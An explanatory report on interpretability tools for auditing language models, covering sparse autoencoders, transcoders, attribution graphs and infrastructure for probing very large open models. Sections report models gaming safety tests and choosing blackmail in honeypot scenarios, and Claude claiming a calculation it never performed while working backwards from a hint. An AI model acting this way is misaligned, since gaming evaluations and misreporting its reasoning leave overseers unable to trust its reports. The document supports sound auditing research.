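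*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two tools by inserting their outputs into a running model. On Gemma 2 2B, with 131,072 features of which 32 were active at a time, the SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 1.60 percent and the skip-transcoder by 0.53 percent. Descriptions of the skip-transcoder's features also scored higher on the detection test explained earlier, at 79.6 percent against 75.8 percent for the SAE's. Absorption was about as common in skip-transcoders as in SAEs. But some of the gain in accuracy comes from W_skip, a component that an auditor cannot read. Nobody has labelled what passes through it, and the researchers left its analysis for later.

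Transcoders are most useful for following a computation from layer to layer. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, one transcoder feature affects a later one only through multiplication and addition, so they can calculate its contribution exactly. Attribution graphs depend on this property. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature read at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, which gives simpler graphs. But the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google DeepMind trained this type only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. This suggests that it would be hard to use on a frontier model.

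### What is in the release, and what it took

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, each with a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version with further training. For every layer of all ten models, the release contains SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Each of these three places has four SAEs, which combine a dictionary of about 16,000 or 262,000 features with a target of roughly 10 or 100 active features. Each layer therefore has 12 SAEs, plus eight transcoders. At four depths in each model, the release offers more settings, including residual-stream dictionaries with about a million features.

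McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by training the base dictionaries further on answers that Gemma wrote to prompts from two public collections of user conversations. This extra training matters for audits, which usually concern the chat version, but it used mostly ordinary conversations. The loss rewards features that come up often, so a behaviour that appears only in long agent tasks may have no feature.

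According to Google DeepMind's blog post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The ten Gemma models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than 11 times as many parameters as the models they describe. The total is so high because a single dictionary can have billions of parameters. For the example model with 8,000 numbers per activation, a dictionary of 262,144 features needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each feature, which comes to 4.2 billion parameters for one place in one layer.

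Users avoid nearly all of this. They can download one dictionary at a time, under a licence that allows reuse with attribution, and load it with a few lines of code. They cannot repeat the training, though. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training text of both Gemma Scope releases as proprietary. For the chat versions of Qwen3, it presents dictionaries trained on a public dataset.

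The first Gemma Scope came out in 2024 for Gemma 2, the previous generation of models. It used about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, roughly a fifth as much as Gemma Scope 2, and hundreds of billions of parameters. It included far fewer dictionaries for chat models, so researchers often applied a base model's dictionary to the chat version, hoping the features carried over. Google DeepMind says the first release supported work on hallucinations and on finding secret information in a model.

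### How much the dictionaries capture

McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction quality in two ways, on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The first measure is the share of the variation between activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The second is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The second is closer to what an auditor cares about, since a small reconstruction error could still remove something the model needs.

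The three places in a layer scored about the same on the first measure. On the second, the residual-stream dictionaries did consistently more damage than the others, probably because the output of all earlier layers passes through that point. These are also the dictionaries the team recommends for studying behaviour. For a few SAEs, the researchers added a short round of training on the model's own predictions, to favour features that affect its output.

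Larger dictionaries and longer lists of active features gave better reconstructions but had little effect on how well an AI model could describe the features. Descriptions of rarely active features were slightly more accurate. The paper presents most of these results as curves across settings. According to the paper, researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an outside test of two dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope, each with about 16,000 features, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 38 features active, the reconstruction missed 22.6 percent of the variation. With an average of 76 active, it missed 18.6 percent. Doubling the number of active features a person has to read therefore recovered only four percentage points. The missing fifth may be mostly noise, or it may contain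 concepts that matter, and an auditor cannot tell which by searching the features.

### Looking up a feature on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, hosts these dictionaries publicly. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions without running any model themselves.

An auditor first picks a model and a dictionary. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream dictionaries with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. The auditor can then search by matching a phrase against the features' written descriptions, or by running text of their own through the model and listing the features that respond most. The second method is safer because it doesn't depend on the descriptions being right.

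Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the output words it makes more likely, and the share of tokens on which it is active, with a box for testing new text. One feature in Google DeepMind's blog post seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. To test that, an auditor could paste in a phishing email, a genuine notice from a bank, and a newspaper article about phishing. If all three activate the feature, it may represent the topic of fraud or the style of bank emails, and would be a poor detector of attempted fraud.

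Finally, the auditor checks the feature's effect by steering. In an example from the same post, Gemma normally answers that, as a language model, it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with a set of "pirate" features turned up, it names plundering for treasure as its favourite activity. For more than a handful of texts, the auditor can use Neuronpedia's API or download the dictionary and run it locally.

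The library now covers many models besides Gemma 3. It includes Alibaba's Qwen Scope. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, but they cover only the residual stream, and only one of the seven, with 27 billion parameters, is a chat model. Individual researchers have contributed dictionaries for Gemma 4 and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Goodfire, an interpretability company, contributed one for the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

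That Llama model is the largest named in any dictionary release on the site. The biggest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, 14 times as many as Llama 3.3 70B and 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes. An auditor can't use a Gemma dictionary on a stronger model, because the dictionary's directions have meaning only in the activations of the model it was trained on, or of a close relative. Researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to test whether a method works, but somebody would have to pay to train new dictionaries before applying that method to a frontier model.

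### The dispute over whether SAEs are worth it

Whether SAEs are worth using depends on what they do better than tools that need less compute. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions for the first Gemma Scope, and the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Methods that needed examples got 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained it. An AI judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

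| Method, in Wu and colleagues | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Training a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

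In the two SAE rows, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead of the descriptions. So the dictionaries usually did contain a good feature for the concept, but choosing by description had picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to be about single words. But someone who already has 144 labelled examples doesn't need a dictionary, because subtracting one average activation from another takes almost no computation and did slightly better.

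The detection test was also rather easy, since a method that counts words and ignores their meaning scored 0.914. Some texts used a concept's words in a different sense, but apparently too few to make this method fail. The test is weak evidence about concepts such as deception, which have no typical vocabulary.

Google DeepMind's own interpretability team had reached a similar view from practical work. In March 2025 it reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that were not in their training data. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It repeated this in the post that announced Gemma Scope 2, adding that it still hoped the tools would be useful to others. Releasing the tools is compatible with giving SAE research a lower priority, because improving SAEs takes researchers years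 but outsiders can use finished ones with very little effort.

In response, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that bad descriptions had made SAEs look worse than they are. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They measured how much of each post every feature was active on, compared this with the tags, and kept up to 50 of the best-matching features per forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with those features and scored the answers with AxBench's method. On several forums the average came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting still did better.

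The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags than on the old descriptions, so the tags were probably easier to steer towards. Testing LoRA and the difference between averages on the same tags would show how much of the improvement comes from the SAEs.

Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's results is more useful to auditors. Most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting closed when they measured only whether the concept appeared in the answer. They had picked features mainly for being active on the right posts, and turning those features up made the model write about the right subject. The matching procedure also filtered for features with a strong effect on the output, but removing that filter made little difference. So a carefully chosen label seems to describe what the feature does inside the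 model. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering itself "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.

The case for the simple methods is strong in monitoring, where the operator knows what to look for and can collect examples. An auditor, however, often has no concept to start from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods they tested need to know the concept in advance, and the Stack Exchange procedure needs tagged posts. A dictionary is the only tool in this comparison that can reveal a concept nobody specified, but neither experiment measured how often it does. McDougall and colleagues list this among the open problems for users of Gemma Scope 2, asking whether SAEs can help in auditing games to find out if a model is pursuing a hidden goal.

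## Circuit-tracer: following one answer through a model step by step

A feature dictionary can list the concepts active on each token, but not which of them affected the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show this. Its nodes are mostly features, its arrows represent the effects of one feature on another, and it runs from the words of the prompt to the next token the model produced. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They built on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which described an algorithm for finding the most important paths through a model's transcoder features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open library that builds these graphs for open-weight models.

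### Building the graph

The method first replaces the feed-forward part of every layer with a transcoder that imitates it, which produces only a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested copies of a small research model with 18 layers, using only prompts that the original completed correctly but without very high confidence. The best copy chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of these prompts.

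Two corrections make the copy give the same output as the original model on a single prompt. Researchers add back the error, the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's, at each layer and token. They also record how much each token attended to every earlier one in the original model and hold those attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the vectors between layers. The corrected copy may still respond differently from the original when something changes.

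The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the candidates for the next token. The arrow from an earlier feature s to a later feature t has this weight:

effect of s on t = strength of s × (decoder vector of s · J · encoder vector of t)

The decoder vector is what s adds to the residual stream per unit of strength, and the encoder vector is the direction that t responds to. The matrix J describes how a vector changes on its way from s to t. It includes every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns but excludes routes through other features, so the formula gives only the direct effect. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this version to Gemma 3 4B, with one transcoder per layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, s has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the effect is a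 sum over the layers before t.

In a made-up example, a "Dallas" feature has strength 5 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). An attention head copies half of that feature's output to the last token, where a "Texas" feature has encoder vector (1, 0.5). The direct effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" is 5 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. If all the other arrows into "Texas" add up to 0.5, then, ignoring constants, its score is 3.0, and five-sixths of that comes from "Dallas".

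Each backward pass gives the effects of all earlier nodes on one target, so the computation required grows with the number of active features. A 1,000-token transcript with roughly 100 active features per token would have about 100,000 in total. By default, circuit-tracer keeps at most 7,500. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the same limit, explains that the features left out are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

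Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm ignores whether each effect is positive or negative and converts its size into a share of the receiving node's total input. To calculate a node's influence, it multiplies the shares along each path from that node to the output, then adds the results. If "Texas" supplies 40 percent of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the output, that path gives "Texas" an influence of 20 percent. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence, then the arrows that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

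The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say, and they change how many nodes a reader sees. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 percent left 236. A person then reads the example texts for each remaining feature, labels it, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes".

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did.

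In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" and "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also showed shortcuts, so Haiku seems to have used both the steps through "Texas" and the shortcuts at once.

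The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. For the main test, they built a second graph for a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features, and turned on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

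Outsiders can work through the same steps on Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia hosts a public graph of the Dallas prompt for that model, built with the transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. A user can click on a node to see what feeds into it and what it affects, pin the nodes that seem to stand for Dallas, Texas and capitals, and group them. The user can then make a graph for Oakland and look for the features that replace the "Texas" ones. To swap the features in code, the user specifies each one's layer, token position, number and new strength. According to the library's introductory page, *circuit-tracer*, its tutorial replicates two of Lindsey and colleagues' findings on Gemma 2 2B and runs on a free online GPU.

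A successful swap is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but some of the other confirmations are nearly automatic. With attention fixed, suppressing "Dallas" has to weaken any feature it directly supports, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The indirect effects, especially the change in the answer, are the informative results. To produce them, researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original strength, or activate new ones well above their usual level. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

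The same kind of test gave mixed results on the sum 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The corrected copy as a whole did less well. One layer after a change, its response pointed in much the same direction as the real model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than the long chains that auditors usually want to know about.

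### What the library supports in 2026

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the *circuit-tracer* library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The model must fit on a single GPU. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them only when needed.

Decode Research's *Releases*, the change log kept by the library's maintainers, describes a second way of running models, added in January 2026. It uses NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations. Circuit-tracer had depended on TransformerLens, which supports only models that somebody has rewritten for it. With NNsight, users can trace any model from Hugging Face's Transformers library for which transcoders exist, though a new architecture takes some setting up. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for the installable package, still calls this option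 experimental, slower and less efficient with memory. It lists these ready-made transcoders:

| Open-weight model | Transcoders available |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | per-layer |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | per-layer |
| gpt-oss 20B | cross-layer |

In April, Decode Research added support for a set made for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Until a fix in mid-January, the library ignored the skip connection when it calculated errors for skip-transcoders, so graphs of Gemma 3 made before then make the unexplained part look too large.

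Cross-layer transcoders are useful because they shorten the paths from prompt to output. In an example pair of graphs for the 18-layer model, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. If the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph is easier to read because it omits part of the model's computation.

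They also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours. That is about 18 times the compute for a model about four and a half times as large, although part of the increase comes from the additional features and training text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library meant to make this training scale better.

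### When attention does the work

With attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". One prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B of three. The graph for the answer "B" showed a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, the researchers later found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these mattered.

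A possible solution is to break down the attention score. A model computes how much one token attends to another by comparing a vector from each, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the important pair would presumably be a feature for "this word is Aunt" on the last token and one for "the word before was Aunt" on "Sally". With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs to consider for each attention head and each pair of tokens, which is why the researchers worried about complexity.

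Later tools address this problem. Hanna and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream to the graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia launched graphs that include attention, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs use QK tracing, which follows the comparison between tokens, and Lorsa, a sparse replacement for the attention layers. An auditor could try these tools on questions like the one about World War II, where standard graphs fail, but would have more to read because the graphs also explain attention.

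### Errors and silent features

Error nodes affect other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what causes them. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. These figures understate the problem for anyone following a path, because one error along the way can break the path.

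Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit, measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors. The replacement score counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output without passing through an error. On one example prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. About two-fifths of the influence in the cross-layer graph therefore had no unbroken path from prompt to output.

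The errors tend to be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. People who attack a model deliberately send it text unlike the ordinary text that transcoders learn from.

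Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up a fact about a partly familiar name, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features did not activate, and a standard graph would not show this. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An auditor investigating why a model failed to refuse a request would similarly need to compare it with a version that the model does refuse.

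### How long it takes to read one

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and most of their examples are short, so the share could well be lower for the long transcripts that auditors deal with. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

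Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that Neuronpedia could produce a graph for Gemma 2 2B within seconds and that users had already made almost 5,000, so making the graph is no longer the slow part. Neuronpedia also introduced a new automatic method for labelling features, which shows the labelling model the words that come right after a feature activates. For a feature that makes the model write the number 8, the old method gave the label "citation numbers" and the new one gave "say 8".

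Grouping the features is harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried several kinds of clustering and found that none covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method that also suggests labels. A LessWrong post on the same project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, limits its evidence to short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, whose graphs are already the easiest to read. People can also misread features. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake because arithmetic let them check every possible input, which nobody can do for a feature about refusals or deception.

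### What an auditor can use a graph for

A graph is most useful to an auditor who already has a specific suspicion about one answer. In an example from Anthropic, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. The second finding is stronger, because a calculation that seems to be missing could be hidden in the graph's errors. Anthropic later used graphs in a case involving a rigged tool, to confirm what another interpretability method had read from Claude Opus 4.6's activations.

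An outside auditor could do something similar with an open-weight model. Suppose an agent refuses a harmful task, and the auditor suspects it noticed the word "benchmark" in a file path, as Claude seemed to in a transcript that Transluce examined with Docent. Since February 2026, circuit-tracer has been able to trace the difference between two possible next tokens, such as the first word of a refusal and the first word of a helpful answer. The auditor could use this to check whether features on the file path push towards the refusal, then suppress those features and see if the model helps.

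It also helps to decide beforehand what would count against the suspicion. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions in a study of whether models plan their rhymes. A feature for the rhyming word must be active before the model writes that word, and must affect whether the model writes it.

The auditor still has to choose which answers to trace. At three hours per graph, reading the graphs for 100 prompts would take 300 hours, and only about 25 would be informative at Lindsey and colleagues' rate. Each graph would explain a single token, and a model can reach the same kind of answer in a different way on the next prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme only about half the time in the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the other rhymes or the transcoder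 had missed the features.

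## Reading activations from trillion-parameter open models

Circuit-tracer needs a model that fits on a single GPU, but the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters and need at least eight GPUs. Auditors could study a smaller model instead, but it may not show some of the behaviour they are looking for.

### What only the larger models did

Read and colleagues (2026), at UK AISI, looked for evaluation awareness in open-weight models, and for evaluation gaming, where a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. They found signs of gaming in GLM-5, a model with roughly 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, and awareness in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. They did not find the same in smaller models.

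Their tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, from Anthropic, the model can resort to blackmail. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 25 percent of runs, but it chose blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others.

Two large models are a small sample, and they differ from smaller ones in training as well as size. Later results also suggest that training matters. In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's test on newer models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for recognising the scenario and adjusting its answers, and GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* describes a rise from nearly zero within a few months, which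 seems too fast for size alone to explain. Whatever the mix of size and training behind this, auditors need tools that work on the large, recent models.

UK AISI also used GLM-5 to repeat an Anthropic experiment that steers a model away from its awareness of being tested. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate by about as much as the intended ones. One of the unrelated vectors came from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. If the summary is accurate, a change in behavior after steering is weak evidence that the model was gaming the test unless the change clearly exceeds those from many unrelated vectors. Testing each vector requires running the scenario again on a very large model, so faster tools can improve the evidence by allowing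 more comparisons.

### Why code written for one GPU breaks

GLM-5's weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, *GLM-5*, 2026). An H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 19 of these chips. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes reduces that number, but the weights would still be far too large for one chip.

Operators often split a model across GPUs in two ways at once. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Code written to read every layer from one machine can then reach only some of them. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer. Each GPU multiplies by its own slice of the weights, and then the GPUs add up their partial results.

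Suppose two GPUs share a feed-forward layer that outputs only two numbers. The first GPU computes (0.9, −0.2) and the second computes (0.1, 0.7), so the layer's output is their sum, (1.0, 0.5). A probe with the direction (0.6, 0.8) should give 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the tool reads only the first GPU's result before the two are added, the program still runs without crashing, and the auditor gets a plausible but wrong value of 0.38.

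After the addition, every GPU in the group holds the same complete vector, so a tool that saves it on all eight GPUs stores eight copies. The interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that it reads the residual stream just after this point to avoid assembling the pieces itself. vLLM-Lens, an open tool from UK AISI, reads from one GPU per group. When it steers the model, though, it has to add the steering vector on every GPU to keep the copies identical.

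### Assigning each activation to its token

The other difficulties come from inference servers, programs that run a model for many users at once. Two leading open-source ones are vLLM and SGLang. vLLM-Lens reports that Hugging Face's Transformers library, which much research code uses, runs at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed. Research code usually works on a grid with one row per text and one column per token. An inference server instead joins the tokens of all current requests into one long list to keep the GPUs busy, and it cuts long prompts into pieces to limit how much memory each pass needs.

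For example, take a server that can process 12 tokens per pass. Requests A, B and C have prompts of 5, 3 and 10 tokens. The first pass has room for only four tokens of C. In the second pass, A and B each add one token of their answers, C's last six prompt tokens go through, and a new request D joins with four. Counting from zero, each layer produces these rows of activations:

| Request | First pass | Second pass |
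|---|---|---|
| A | rows 0–4, tokens 0–4 | row 0, token 5 |
| B | rows 5–7, tokens 0–2 | row 1, token 3 |
| C | rows 8–11, tokens 0–3 | rows 2–7, tokens 4–9 |
| D | not yet started | rows 8–11, tokens 0–3 |

Row 8 belongs to C in the first pass and to D in the second. A monitor that missed the change would blame one user for another user's conversation, and a steering vector meant for C would alter the answer to D. To find the right token, the tool needs to know where each request starts in the list, which request it is, and how many of its tokens the server has already processed:

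token number = row − first row of the request in this pass + tokens of the request processed in earlier passes

For row 4 of the second pass, this gives 4 − 2 + 4 = 6, which is C's seventh token. vLLM keeps a list of the boundaries and another of the request identifiers, and vLLM-Lens reads both on every pass. vLLM-Lens can then steer one request, probe a second and leave a third alone in the same batch. vLLM tends to compute a few tokens past the end of an answer, so vLLM-Lens has to discard their activations too.

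Goodfire found that some of SGLang's records change meaning between the two phases of a request. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and can process many tokens at once. In the second, decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, which is much slower per token. An auditor with finished transcripts can feed them in as prompts and needs only prefill, but studying how steering changes an answer requires decode.

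### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers can avoid most of this work if somebody else runs the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a library and a hosted service for this. The researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes activations. The library, NNsight, delays running the code and records it as an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where they connect to the model. NNsight then sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose servers carry out the operations while the model runs and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

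In one example, three lines of code set three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the", which makes the model write "lie" instead of "truth". The same code can run on the researcher's machine or, with one extra setting, on NDIF. When a model spans several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph, and NDIF's software collects the results.

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model because the service accepts graphs rather than arbitrary programs, and no user's changes persist after their experiment. Anthropic's internal system Garçon, which runs arbitrary code, needs a separate copy of the model for each user.

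Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard intervention on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both on a machine reserved for one researcher and remotely on NDIF, which had already loaded the models. On the reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF added a roughly constant network delay but was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

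They also compared NDIF with Petals, a network in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at running a model unchanged. NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because with Petals the researcher's computer has to receive them, edit them and send them back.

The advantage in loading time applies only to models that NDIF keeps loaded. In April 2026, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, from NDIF, listed four such models. The largest by far was Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters. NDIF also offered to load other models on demand, and had recruited pilot users for this option the previous autumn (NDIF, 2025).

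Northeastern University developed the service with a US supercomputing centre, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and researchers can use it free of charge. In June, NDIF listed its hardware as one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight have 1,128 in total. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for Llama-3.1-405B, which needs 810 gigabytes, but not for a trillion-parameter model, which needs 2,000. At one byte per parameter, the larger model would fit but leave little room for anything else. NDIF uses a one-trillion-parameter model as the example in its plans, so it clearly intends to host models of that size.

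The shortage of hardware has affected which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used no model that scored above 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent. *NDIF*, a more recent abstract about the project, still says that most interpretability studies use small models because computing power is limited.

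### Reading activations on a fast server

Researchers with their own GPUs can add an interpretability tool to an inference server. vLLM-Lens is one such tool for vLLM, and it works with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework. An auditor can question a model and run a probe on the same conversation. Previously, researchers usually generated the text with vLLM and then ran it again through slower software to get the activations.

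The developers of vLLM-Lens tested its speed by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, a 2022 model from Meta, and saving the activations of every token at one layer. On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations. By these figures, plain vLLM is about ten times as fast as Transformers, so nearly all of the gain over Transformers comes from vLLM itself.

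The developers acknowledge that they ran every tool on the cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for. They did not test NNsight's remote service. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so the 10.6 figure may already be out of date. However, the developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in real audits, which mix steering, probes and plain questioning in one batch.

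The ranking also depends on the task. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed an intervention on a single batch of 32 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, NNsight and TransformerLens both took about a third of a second. Inference servers have an advantage when generating long answers or scheduling a stream of requests, and this test involved neither. For a few short prompts, a researcher may as well use the most convenient library.

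For large models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-play, using machines with four H100s each:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5, one byte per parameter | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

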